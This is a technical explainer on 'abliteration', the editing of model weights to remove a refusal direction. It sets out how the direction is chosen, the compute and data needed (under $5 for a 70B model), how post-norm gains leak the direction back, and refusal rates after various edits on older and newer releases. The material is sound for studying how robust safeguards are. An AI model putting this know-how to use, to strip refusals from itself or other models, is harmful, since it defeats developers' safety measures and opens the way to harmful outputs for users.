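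Take the edited module from the earlier worked example, whose output (0.8, −0.6) has no component along r = (0.6, 0.8). The output's root mean square is √0.5, or about 0.707, and dividing by that gives (1.131, −0.849). This is still perpendicular to r, because dividing a vector by a single number does not change its direction. Now let the gains be 1 and 1.5. The vector that joins the stream is (1.131, −1.273), and its dot product with r is

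0.6 × 1.131 − 0.8 × 1.273 ≈ −0.34.

The two terms of the dot product no longer cancel because the gains have scaled one more than the other. If both gains were 1.5, the vector would be (1.697, −1.273), the terms would again be equal and opposite, and the vector would have no component along r. Differences between the gains therefore cause the leak, and their overall size only scales it.

Young identifies this leak in Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, four of the eight models in his main comparison. None of them was among the 13 models in the original paper. The learned gains are far from equal, and Young notes that many are close to zero. But we can't infer the size of the leak from this, because in a real model the leak is a sum of thousands of positive and negative terms that partly cancel. Young did not measure it in the running models.

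Even with equal gains, the edit would not exactly match ablation in a post-norm model. This result is also derived here. Suppose the module in the worked example, whose output before the edit was (5, 5), has a post-norm with both gains equal to 1. Ablation acts on the stream, after the normalisation has turned (5, 5) into (1, 1). Removing the component along r then leaves (0.16, −0.12). The weight edit acts before the normalisation, so the module outputs (0.8, −0.6), which the normalisation scales up to (1.13, −0.85). Both results are perpendicular to r, but the second is about seven times as long.

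The gap is so wide because nearly all of (5, 5) lies along r. If r accounted for 5% of the output's squared length, the edited output would be only about 2.6% too long. Still, the remaining output grows most in the modules that write most strongly along r.

A common variant of the edit can put part of r back even in a model without post-norm. After the edit, this variant restores each row of the writing matrix to its original length to keep activations at their usual scale. Each row produces one entry of the output, so rescaling the rows by different factors has a similar effect to unequal gains.

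### What happened when the edit allowed for the gains

To test whether the leak matters for refusal, Young ran a control on all four post-norm models. He took the variant that restores row lengths and corrected it for the output gains. He also kept the row lengths from reintroducing r, so the control tests removing both leaks together.

An automatic judge, WildGuard, identified refusals in the responses to 972 harmful test prompts. The corrected version left less refusal than the uncorrected one on every model. The difference was 4.2 percentage points on Gemma-2-27B, 19.9 on Gemma-4-31B, 3.1 on OLMo-2-32B and 7.5 on Olmo-3.1-32B. Young concludes that the leak matters for this variant and that its effect varies between releases, because the correction made more difference on the newer model of each pair.

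The four results agree in direction, but each depends on a single automated search for the edit's settings. When Young repeated such searches on two smaller models with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points. Three of the four differences in the control are smaller than that.

The largest difference, on Gemma-4-31B, came with serious damage to the model. Its average score on five capability benchmarks fell by 21.4 points, and its score on HumanEval, a coding test, by 53.0. Some of the fall in refusal may therefore come from this wider damage rather than from closing the leak. OLMo-2-32B lost 8.1 points on the same average. Across the 42 edited models in the main analysis, the change in this average ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points.

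OLMo-2-32B lost nearly all its refusal even to the uncorrected edit, so the leak does not make post-norm a defence. The leak also does not explain why the newer Olmo model kept so much more refusal than the older one, because the gap only fell from 61.4 points with the uncorrected edit to 57.0 with the corrected one. Young did not correct the other two direction-based methods in the main comparison, so their results on these four models may still include some leakage.

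### When one matrix serves as both embedding and output

Some models reuse the embedding table at the end, scoring each possible next token by the dot product of the final vector with that token's entry in the table. Editing the embedding then also changes the output matrix, which breaks an assumption of the proof that this matrix stays unchanged.

This would be harmless if the final vector had no component along r, because removing r from the table entries would then leave the dot products unchanged. After a complete edit, the stream has no such component. But most models normalise the stream once more before computing the scores, and if the gains of this last normalisation are unequal, they can reintroduce a component along r, whether or not the model is post-norm elsewhere.

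Suppose the stream ends at (0.8, −0.6) and the final gains are 1 and 1.5, so the vector used for scoring is (1.131, −1.273), as before. Take a token whose table entry is (2, 1). Ablation does not change the table, so the token scores 2 × 1.131 − 1.273 ≈ 0.99. In the edited model the entry is (0.8, −0.6), so the token scores about 1.67. The two models have identical streams but assign different probabilities to the next token.

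The change in a token's score depends on how much of its table entry lies along r. This change would be most troublesome if r were close to the entry for a word that often begins a refusal, such as "I". Arditi and colleagues exclude candidate directions from the last fifth of the layers because removing a direction like that could block the word itself. Their rule probably also keeps the score change small for those words, but it may not do so for the rest of the vocabulary.

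If the model uses the same embedding table for input and output, giving it a separate, unedited copy for the output restores exact equivalence. Leaving the shared table unedited also preserves the output matrix, but then each token's starting component along r stays in the residual stream.

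## What data, gradients and computing does the edit need?

Arditi and colleagues present weight orthogonalization as simpler than earlier ways of removing refusal because it needs no gradient-based optimisation and no examples of harmful answers. Both are true of their version. However, someone still has to sort a few hundred prompts into harmful and harmless ones, and choosing a good direction can mean running the model tens of thousands of times. Some later versions also fit the edit itself to data. The broader claim that the edit needs no training and no labelled data is therefore only partly right.

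### Why the original method needs no gradients

To train a model, developers choose a loss, a number that is lower when the model's outputs are better. They then compute the loss's gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. Computing the gradient takes a forward run through the model, then a backward pass through its layers that uses intermediate values saved from the forward run. No formula gives the best weights directly, so developers change the weights slightly and repeat the process.

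Weight orthogonalization computes the refusal direction r as a difference in means, then replaces a weight matrix W with W − r rᵀW. Neither step has a learning rate or a stopping point, and the same activations always give the same r and the same edited weights. The user only needs to collect the model's activations on some prompts, which an ordinary forward pass produces, so a computer that can run the model can usually edit it too.

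The difference-in-means formula measures how average activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Unlike a training loss for refusal, it doesn't measure refusal, so it doesn't identify which change to the model would reduce refusal the most. The original method compensates by computing many candidate directions and testing each one on the model.

### What the prompts have to provide

The prompts don't need answers, because the model computes the template-token activations used for r before it starts writing its reply. By contrast, a fine-tuning run in the same paper used 243 harmful requests paired with answers.

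The prompts do need labels, but only weak ones. Each is marked harmful or harmless, with no information about how the model should reply, what kind of harm a request involves or how serious it is. Arditi and colleagues used 320 labeled prompts: 128 harmful and 128 harmless to estimate the candidate directions, and another 32 of each to choose among them. Labeling took them little work because they drew the harmful prompts from public collections of harmful requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca. They also removed any overlap with the prompts they later used to test the edited models.

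A simple calculation suggests why a hundred or so prompts of each kind may be enough. Suppose that activations within each set typically lie twice as far from their own average as the two true averages lie from each other. The average of n prompts then has a typical error of 2/√n times that gap, and the difference between two such averages has an error of √(8/n) times the gap. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random errors are nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so the estimated direction has a cosine similarity with the true one of about

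1 / √(1 + 8/n).

With 8 prompts of each kind this is 0.71, and with 128 it is 0.97. Young used 400 of each in his study of older and newer releases, which would raise it only to 0.99. These figures use an invented spread, and real models will differ, but the error always shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many.

Extra prompts reduce only the random part of the error. If the harmful prompts are all commands and the harmless ones are all questions, r will include the difference between commands and questions, however many prompts are used. Matching the two sets closely can reduce this error, but it can also leave no usable direction. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tested topic matching on a 2-billion-parameter model with ten harmful prompts per setting. Harmless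 prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones gave no usable direction, but general harmless prompts did.

### Why a direction has to be selected

Difference-in-means gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and template position. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and its template adds five tokens after the instruction, so there are 400 candidates. Nearly all of them will separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones to some extent, but that does not mean the model uses them to refuse. For example, if harmful requests happened to be shorter than harmless ones, a direction that tracks length would separate the two sets quite well, but ablating it might not change refusal.

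The candidate directions also come from different layers. In the early layers, the model may not yet have combined the words of the request into anything relevant to refusal. Arditi and colleagues exclude the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may represent a particular word.

Among the remaining layers, the one that gives the best direction varies a lot between models. Llama 2 70B and Qwen 72B both have 80 layers, but the selected direction came from about a quarter of the way through the first and more than three quarters of the way through the second. The direction came from the last template token in nine of the 13 models and from an earlier one in the other four. A fixed rule for choosing the layer and token would therefore have missed the best candidate in many of the models.

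The length of the difference vector before scaling is not a reliable measure of how strongly the direction affects the model's behaviour. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so activations tend to get longer with depth, and the difference between two averages can grow with them without having a greater effect. To find out what a direction does, one has to remove or add it and see how the model responds.

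### The three checks

Hundreds of candidates are too many to judge by reading full replies. Arditi and colleagues use a shortcut based on the first token of the reply. Each family of models begins most of its refusals with one or two particular tokens. If P is the total probability the model gives to those tokens, the refusal score is

log(P / (1 − P)).

The score is 0 when P is one half, about 4.6 when P is 99% and about −4.6 when P is 1%. Computing it takes one forward pass per prompt, and the model doesn't have to write a reply. The researchers also used the score to filter their validation and test prompts. They dropped harmful prompts that the unmodified model seemed unlikely to refuse and harmless prompts that it seemed likely to refuse, so the labels partly reflect the model's own behaviour.

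The selection then looks at three things for each candidate:

- Does refusal fall? The researchers ablate the direction and average the refusal score over the 32 harmful validation prompts. A lower average is better.
- Can the direction induce refusal? They add the unscaled vector at its own layer and average the score over the 32 harmless prompts. The average has to be above zero.
- Does harmless behaviour stay nearly the same? They ablate the direction on the harmless prompts and measure the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without ablation. KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the average has to be below 0.1.

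Among the candidates that pass the second and third checks, the one with the lowest score on the first becomes r.

The limit on KL divergence allows a noticeable change on any one prompt. Suppose the unmodified model would begin its reply to a harmless request with "Here" 90% of the time, and ablation lowers this to 72% while the other possible first words keep their relative proportions. The divergence is then

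0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.72) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.28) ≈ 0.098,

which is just inside the limit. The selected directions averaged between 0.014 and 0.092. Without this check, the selection could favour a direction whose removal simply breaks the model.

The check on inducing refusal supports the claim that the direction mediates refusal, so someone who only wants to suppress refusal could skip this check. Llama 3 70B barely passed, with an average score of 0.126, or a refusal probability of about 53%. The next lowest average among the 13 models was 1.1. On the main measure, the selected directions scored between −4.2 and −14.4. A score of −4.2 corresponds to a refusal probability of about 1.4%.

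The shortcut has weaknesses. For the Llama 3 models, it counts only the token "I" as the start of a refusal. The edited Llama 3 70B began its answer to one test prompt with "I'm happy to help!", which would count as a sign of refusal. The shortcut can also miss refusals that begin with another word. These errors matter less for ranking candidates on the same prompts than for measuring how often an edited model refuses. To measure refusal rates, the researchers generated replies of up to 512 tokens and used other metrics.

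Choosing the best of several hundred candidates on 32 prompts also favours candidates that happen to suit those prompts. The winner's validation score will therefore tend to be slightly better than its score on new prompts, and measuring its true performance requires a separate test set.

### Counting the operations

The estimate below covers the compute each step needs for Llama 3 70B. It is calculated from the model's public dimensions and a standard rule for the compute used in a forward pass, not taken from a published measurement.

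The residual stream in this model has 8,192 dimensions. The 80 attention output matrices have 8,192 × 8,192 entries each, or 5.4 billion weights in total. The 80 MLP output matrices have 8,192 × 28,672 entries each, which adds 18.8 billion. The embedding table has a row for each of 128,256 tokens and adds 1.1 billion. The edit therefore changes 161 matrices with about 25 billion weights, a little over a third of the model.

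Computing rᵀW takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Multiplying r by that result and subtracting the product from W takes one multiplication and one subtraction per weight. That makes four operations per weight, or about 100 billion for 25 billion weights.

A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so Llama 3 70B needs about 140 billion operations to process one token. Editing the whole model therefore takes less arithmetic than processing one token.

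This count assumes multiplying rᵀ by W first, then r by the result. Building the full matrix r rᵀ first and multiplying W by it would take about 16,000 operations per weight. Even then, the edit would take only as much computation as processing about 3,000 tokens.

The model runs that produce r take far more computing than the edit itself. Estimating all the candidate directions takes one run for each of the 256 prompts, because a single run provides the activations at every layer and position. Testing each candidate takes 96 runs: 32 harmful prompts with the direction ablated, 32 harmless prompts with it added, and the same 32 harmless prompts with it ablated. Testing 400 candidates therefore takes 38,400 runs.

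| Step | Prompt runs | Operations | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the candidates | 256 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.7% |
| Selecting one of them | 38,400 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 99.3% |
| Editing the weights | none | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 0.00005% |

Selection takes 150 times as many runs as estimation, regardless of prompt length. Skipping the candidates from the last fifth of the layers would eliminate a fifth of the runs, but selection would still account for over 99% of the total.

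Selecting by reading replies would take much more computing. With replies of 512 tokens, the first check alone would require generating about 6.5 million tokens, while the shortcut processes about 1.5 million prompt tokens for all three checks. Generation is also slower per token, because the model must finish one token before starting the next but can process all of a prompt's tokens together.

The arithmetic of the edit takes less time than reading the matrices it changes and saving the new versions. At two bytes per weight, these matrices occupy about 50 gigabytes.

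The comparison with one token holds less well for mixture-of-experts models. The edit changes every expert, but each token passes through only a few, so the edit can take as much computation as running the model on several tokens or more. This is still very little compared with the computation needed for selection.

### Reported time and cost

Arditi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a cluster of eight NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards, each with 48 gigabytes of memory. One card was enough for models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the larger models ran on four because they needed more memory. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight takes up about 140 gigabytes, which would nearly fill three of these cards.

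Generating and selecting the directions took about five minutes for the smaller models and about an hour for the larger ones. These are round figures for groups of models, but they fit the operation count well. Qwen 14B has about a fifth as many weights as Qwen 72B and half as many layers, so selection should need about a tenth of the operations, and the reported time is about a twelfth as long. The larger models ran on four GPUs instead of one, but when each GPU holds different layers, the GPUs mostly work one at a time, so the extra ones add memory more than speed.

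The researchers estimate that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model takes less than $5 of computing. Renting four GPUs for an hour would stay within that figure if each cost less than $1.25 per hour. The estimate covers one run of the finished method on an already trained model, and excludes the cost of training the model and developing the method.

If selection takes nearly all the time, skipping it should make the edit much faster. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four tools on 16 models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, using an A100 graphics card. One tool estimates the directions once, picks layers by the size of the difference between the averages, and edits the weights. It took about two minutes. Another tool tries 50 edits and keeps a good one. It took about 45 minutes on average, and between 33 and 109 minutes on the eight models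 with reported times.

This is a fair comparison of speed, but it does not show that the fast edit removes as much refusal as the slow one, because Young reports refusal rates only for the tool that searches. Picking layers by the size of the difference also assumes that a larger difference has more effect on refusal, whereas the original selection method measures that effect directly.

Less powerful hardware can be enough for smaller models. The two-minute tool stores each weight in four bits and processes the model in pieces, so it needs less than 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, while full-precision methods need 16 to 24.

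Testing an edit can take longer than making it. In the same study, a full set of capability benchmarks for one 7-billion-parameter model took four to six hours on a graphics card. In the 2026 study of older and newer releases, Young recorded 32.7 hours searching for edits, 33.8 hours evaluating models and 2.9 hours running automatic judges on their replies. Someone who doesn't need to know what else the edit changed can skip most of the evaluation.

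### When "training-free" stops being accurate

The original method involves some fitting, because it scores hundreds of candidates for r on data and keeps the best. But the list of candidates is fixed in advance, and once r is chosen, the formula determines the edit to each matrix. Later versions also tune where and how strongly to edit.

In the 2026 study, each search ran 100 trials. In a typical trial, the program builds an edit, has the edited model answer 100 harmful prompts with up to 100 tokens each, and counts the replies that contain typical refusal phrases. It also measures how far the model's first-token probabilities have moved on 100 harmless prompts. After an initial random phase, it uses earlier results to choose the next edit. A complete search generates up to a million tokens and uses 1,000 sorted prompts (including the 800 for estimating directions), compared with 320 for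 the original method.

The search computes no gradients when it only tunes such settings. But it repeatedly adjusts an edit to lower a score measured on data, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by training. Like training, it can overfit, by finding an edit that works better on the 100 harmful prompts than on others. This is one reason to judge the result on separate prompts, as Young did. The search still needs no prepared harmful answers, but the edited model writes replies to harmful requests during the procedure, which doesn't happen when selection uses only first-token probabilities.

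On models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, a search for an edit based on refusal directions took a median of 18 minutes on one NVIDIA H200. The 2025 searches took more than twice as long, although they used smaller models and half as many trials. The hardware and software had both changed, so these times depend at least as much on the implementation as on the method.

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), a newer variant in the same study, uses gradients and does not compute a refusal direction. For each matrix it edits, it records the outputs on harmless and harmful prompts, then looks for a change to the matrix that keeps the outputs on harmless prompts the same and moves the outputs on harmful prompts towards them. No formula gives this change, so L-BFGS, a standard numerical method, improves it step by step using the gradient of a loss.

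For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, ARA at its usual setting fits 400,000 numbers, while the original edit fits none because r and W determine it completely. The median ARA search lasted 81 minutes.

ARA uses gradients, but it still differs from ordinary training because it treats each matrix separately. It computes the gradients from that matrix's own inputs and outputs, so it doesn't need to backpropagate through the whole model. Young's description of abliteration as needing no "end-to-end gradient training" therefore still applies to ARA.

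Wollschläger and colleagues find their refusal cones by gradient descent. As Young describes the method, it searches for directions that suppress refusal when removed, induce it when added, and leave other behaviour unchanged. The loss is built from essentially the same three checks that the original method used to select a direction. Optimizing r requires backpropagation through the model, but the model's weights stay fixed. The user can then remove the learned direction with the same projection as before.

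## How completely does the edit remove refusal?

Weight orthogonalization removed most refusal from the chat models of 2024. Models released since then still refuse anywhere from under 1% to 90% of harmful requests after the edit, depending on the model and the version of the edit. The figure also depends on how researchers count refusals, and two common methods disagree much more often on edited models than on unedited ones.

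### Counting refusals

The simplest method is to search each reply for stock phrases. For their refusal score, Arditi and colleagues compiled a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted any reply containing one as a refusal. This catches memorized refusals but ignores the rest of the reply, so gibberish counts as compliance. They therefore added a safety score, using Llama Guard 2, a model Meta trained to detect harmful content, to label each reply safe or unsafe.

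Other judge models measure slightly different things. WildGuard labels whether a reply is a refusal. HarmBench, a standard set of harmful test requests, comes with a classifier that labels whether a reply does what the request asked. The attack success rate is the share of replies that do. StrongREJECT scores each reply from 0 to 1, and its score also reflects how specific and convincing the reply is.

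A reply, such as a vague or off-topic one, can count as neither a refusal nor a successful attack. In Young's 2026 comparison of older and newer releases, WildGuard labelled the refusals from the larger edited models, and the HarmBench classifier labelled only 75.1% of the remaining replies as harmful compliance. At that rate, a model that refuses 10% of requests would have an attack success rate of about 68%, not 90%.

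Young also compared phrase matching with WildGuard on the same replies. The two methods disagreed on about 8% of replies from unedited models and about 28% from edited models. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, fell from 0.73 to 0.39. Much of the disagreement comes from long answers that comply but add a warning or disclaimer. Phrase matching counts these as refusals, and WildGuard usually doesn't. Over full replies, the refusal rate from phrase matching was 8.4 percentage points higher than the rate from WildGuard. The gap was 17.7 points among replies that reached the 512-token limit, while among shorter replies phrase matching gave a slightly lower rate than WildGuard.

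Restricting the phrase search to the first 100 tokens reduced the average gap to 0.5 points, but errors in opposite directions offset each other in that average. The two measures still differed by 7.0 points on a typical edited model, which is enough to reverse a comparison between two models with fairly close scores.

Young had no human labels to show which measure was right. He cites earlier work by Xie and colleagues, in which phrase matching agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.37, WildGuard at 0.61, and judge models fine-tuned for the task at about 0.81. These results favour WildGuard over phrase matching, but Young points out that WildGuard has not been compared with human raters on replies from edited models. A second judge model, Qwen3Guard, agreed with WildGuard at 0.82, which is reassuring unless the two make the same mistakes.

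### The 2024 results

Arditi and colleagues first tested directional ablation on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The 13 models refused nearly all of them without the intervention, but ablating r reduced refusals and led the models to produce replies that Llama Guard 2 labelled unsafe. Because the weight edit is equivalent to ablation, the researchers concluded from this result that the edit could nearly eliminate refusal.

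They then tested the edited weights of six of the models on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each model's default system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | Unedited, default prompt | Edited, default prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
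| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made little difference on Qwen 7B (seven requests out of 159), but it cut the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B by 57 percentage points. HarmBench's rules require the default prompt, which makes sense for a closed model whose developer controls the prompt. Someone who has the weights can leave the prompt out, so the last column better shows what the edit makes possible.

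The edited Llama 2 7B can't write r to its residual stream, yet with its default prompt it still failed to comply with 77% of the requests. The prompt must therefore be able to affect the reply through something other than r. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety rules, while Qwen's is minimal. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the wording does not account for the whole difference between the two families' results, and that the families may respond differently to system-level instructions in general.

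Even without a system prompt, the two larger Llama 2 models complied with only about three in five requests. The other responses may include both refusals and poor answers, which the attack success rate doesn't separate. The edit also did worse on Llama 2 than GCG, an attack that searches for a separate string of text to add to each request. With default system prompts, GCG reached 34.5% on Llama 2 7B. On Qwen 7B, the edit did as well as GCG, which reached 79.5%.

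Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to untested or future models. They described the paper as an existence proof for a refusal direction, not a careful study of how best to find one.

### Have newer models become harder to edit?

The developer of ARA, the gradient-based variant, claims that edits based on a refusal direction increasingly fail on the latest models. Young tested this claim in November 2026 by comparing an older and a newer release from each of several model families. The models in four of his pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters each, and those in a fifth pair are smaller. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

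Young applied three direction-based edits to every model. The first removes the plain difference-in-means direction. The second makes that direction perpendicular to the average harmless activation before removing it, and restores the rows of each matrix to their original lengths. The third removes up to four directions. He tried a fourth direction-based edit on the small pair only, and ran ARA on all ten models for comparison.

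Every combination of model and method got the same search budget. Each search kept the edit that left the fewest refusal phrases, among those with a KL divergence of at most 0.1 on harmless prompts. WildGuard then labelled the edited model's replies to 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used. Young counts removal as harder on the newer model if more refusal remains under these fixed conditions.

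The table gives the percentage of the 972 prompts that each model refused, with the older release first. The averages for the direction-based edits are calculated here from Young's figures for each method.

| Pair | Unedited | Direction-based edits, average | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 77 → 90 | 31 → 42 | 6 → 40 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88 → 89 | 61 → 66 | 27 → 1 |
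| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83 → 84 | 21 → 58 | 13 → 11 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 56 → 74 | 14 → 13 | 5 → 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72 → 88 | 25 → 42 | 5 → 19 |

After direction-based edits, the newer release kept between 1 point less refusal (Mistral Small) and 37 points more (OLMo) than the older one. After ARA, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. Young's hypothesis required the newer model to keep more refusal under every method, and none of the four larger pairs met that condition. He concludes that removal has not become uniformly harder.

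The averages hide large differences between methods. The edit with the perpendicular direction left 65.0% refusal on Olmo-3.1-32B and 3.6% on the older OLMo. The edit with up to four directions left 41.7% and 27.3%. The plain difference-in-means edit did not reduce refusal on Gemma-4-31B, where the edited model refused 90.1% of the prompts and the original 89.3%. ARA brought the same model down to 0.6%, so the plain edit's failure does not mean that Gemma 4 resists abliteration.

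### How much of the difference is noise?

When Young repeated the ten searches on the small pair with a new random seed, refusal changed significantly in every case, by as much as 25.2 points. ARA had left 14.2 points more refusal on the newer model than on the older one with the first seed, but it left no more with the second.

From these repeats, Young estimates that one edited model's refusal rate has a standard deviation of about 9.2 points between runs. The difference between two models, each edited once, then has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points. Only five of the 16 comparisons between older and newer models in the four larger pairs show a difference of more than twice that. Averaging three methods reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 13 / √3, or about 7.5 points, so the OLMo increase of 36.9 points (95% interval 22.1 to 51.7) is still much larger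 than the variation expected between runs.

This calculation assumes that the noise is equally large at every refusal rate. The noise could be largest near 50% and smaller near 0% and 100%, where there is less room to move, but ten pairs of runs are too few to tell. If the noise does vary this way, the OLMo increase is the only change in either the average direction-based result or the ARA result that still stands out from the noise, and it no longer does at the upper end of the noise estimate. Both calculations also apply noise measured on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters to models several times larger.

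Three of the newer models already refused 13 to 18 points more than their predecessors before any edit. Subtracting that difference leaves almost no increase for the two Qwen pairs and turns Mistral Small's result into a 19-point decrease. The unedited OLMo models refused at nearly the same rate, so a higher starting point does not explain their increase.

The Gemma increase depends on the test prompts. Young took 772 of the 972 prompts from public collections and the other 200 from a bank of malicious-code requests that he had helped compile. Direction-based edits left 49.3 points more refusal in the newer Gemma than in the older one on the code requests, but 6.8 points less on the public prompts. For OLMo, refusal rose on both sets, by 4.8 and 45.2 points respectively.

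The study is a single-author preprint, and the models in each pair differ in size, architecture and training data as well as age, but it shows that a result from one pair can't be assumed to hold for another. Its refusal rates are upper bounds on how much refusal must remain after an edit, because a different search or a looser limit on KL divergence might remove more. Young also tested eight edited versions of five of the same models, published by other people, and four of them refused less than his best edit of the same model. The refusal rate on Qwen3.8-27B was 1.4% for the published version and 14.0% for Young's, and on Olmo-3.1-32B it was 0.7% and 10.8%, respectively.

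### Models that reason before answering

Young switched reasoning off, but many current models write a chain of thought before they reply. In these models, the choice of whether to refuse could happen before, during or after the chain of thought, whereas in a model that replies directly it has to happen by the time the reply starts.

To test whether the model decides to refuse before or during its reasoning, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and then five replies for each chain. Suppose every reply after one chain scores 0 on StrongREJECT and every reply after another scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across the two chains but 0 within each, so the choice of chain accounts for all of the variation. If the model had decided before it began to reason, fixing the chain would not reduce the variation in this way.

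Fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation in all four models studied. In GPT-OSS-20B, the remaining standard deviation averaged 0.003. Refusal is therefore not always determined before these models start to reason, although on many prompts they refuse whatever chain they write.

The researchers then looked for the point where the outcome becomes fixed. They took 32 prompts per model where different chains led to opposite outcomes, cut each chain off after every sentence, and had the model continue from there. In a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its larger model R1, the first few sentences fixed most outcomes, and often the first sentence alone did. Two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead consistently to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. OpenAI had trained it to reason about safety rules, while the Llama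 model had only learned to imitate another model's reasoning, which may explain the difference. But the two models also differ in size, and the researchers chose the prompts because their outcomes varied.

A refusal direction can therefore be computed from more than one place in the text. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one from the template tokens just before the reasoning and another from the reasoning tokens. They tested ablating each direction on 487 held-out prompts, counting a prompt as refused if its replies averaged below 0.4 on StrongREJECT.

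| Model | No ablation | Direction from the prompt's end | Direction from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 8B, trained on R1's reasoning | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's reasoning | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

The edit looks less complete on the 24 prompts that all four models had always refused. Average scores after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B between 0.50 and 0.60. These scores can be consistent with the table, because a prompt that a model refuses half the time averages about 0.5 but is not counted there as refused.

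Some of the low scores come from unfinished replies rather than refusals. GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 39.9% of its replies to the 24 prompts when the researchers ablated the direction taken from the end of the prompt, in some cases because it fell into loops or gibberish. They scored these replies as 0. The average over all replies was 0.562, so the finished ones must have averaged about 0.94.

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation works less reliably on reasoning models than on other chat models. The comparison with the 2024 results is loose because the prompts and scoring differ. They also found low cosine similarity between the two directions in each model, which suggests to them that more than one direction contributes to refusal.

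### Why some refusal survives

Some of the refusal that survives an edit can be explained without a theory of how models represent refusal. In post-norm models, part of r can re-enter the stream, and a limited search may miss a better edit. The explanations below concern the geometry of refusal itself, and they rely on Young's summaries for the work of Wollschläger, McGrath, Joad, Wang, Pan, Piras and Labunets.

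**An offset.** Ablation sets the component along r to zero, on the assumption that zero means "no refusal". In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue that this need not be true, because typical activations can lie far from zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the component along r that harmless prompts have on average. Their method removes an activation's component along r and puts that average back:

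x′ = x − r rᵀx + r rᵀm,

where m is the mean activation on harmless prompts. In the earlier two-number example, ablation moved both averages to (0.16, −0.12). The affine version moves the harmful average to (1, 1), the harmless average, which stays where it was.

Refusal could survive ablation if an offset put zero closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. Suppose the components along r average 1 for harmful prompts and −4 for harmless ones. Ablation sets both averages to zero, which moves the harmful average a fifth of the way towards the harmless one, and the harmless average four fifths of the way towards the harmful one. The edited model should then start to refuse harmless requests. Young's results suggest that this is rare. Refusal of harmless prompts fell significantly in 41 of his 42 edited models. The exception was Gemma-4-31B, where the edit failed for reasons he did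 not test.

Marshall and colleagues tested their method on ten models by steering activations at a single layer. Their most striking result came from an RWKV model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made it produce nonsense, while the affine version, which restores the harmless average, kept it coherent. This is evidence about damage to the model more than about surviving refusal. The affine version did not control refusal perfectly. On Llama 3 8B, it worked best when it pushed activations somewhat past the harmless average.

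Young's comparison partly tests the offset account, although he did not design it to. If a direction is perpendicular to the average harmless activation, the harmless average along it is already zero, so ablation and the affine version agree at the layer where the direction was computed. On all ten models, the edit that uses such a direction left 3 to 60 points less refusal than the plain edit. This fits the idea that the offset matters, but there are other possible explanations. That edit also restores the matrix rows to their original lengths, and an edit that disturbs harmless prompts less can be made stronger before it reaches the limit on KL divergence.

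**Compensation by later layers.** McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they disabled one component of a language model, later layers partly made up for the loss. The same could happen with refusal. After a complete edit, no layer can write along r, so any compensation would have to use another direction. Young's edits vary in strength from layer to layer, so later layers could still write along r.

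The 2023 experiments on Llama 2 fit this account, because the model kept refusing after the researchers damped the six most important heads. The results would fit equally well if the model had several active routes to refusal all along. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring whether later layers change their output after the edit, which Young did not do.

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. If so, an edited model may still recognise a harmful request, and that recognition might lead it to refuse by another route. Adding the harmfulness direction made their models refuse some harmless requests, but this effect may have depended on the refusal direction, in which case the edit would block it.

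Other evidence suggests that recognising harm is often not enough to cause refusal. When Zhao and colleagues steered models away from refusal, the models still recognised harm. In examples published by Yamaguchi and colleagues, ablated models write in their reasoning that a request is illegal and then answer it. Recognition of harm that survives the edit may explain the remaining warnings better than the remaining refusals, and phrase matching often fails to distinguish the two.

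### One direction or several?

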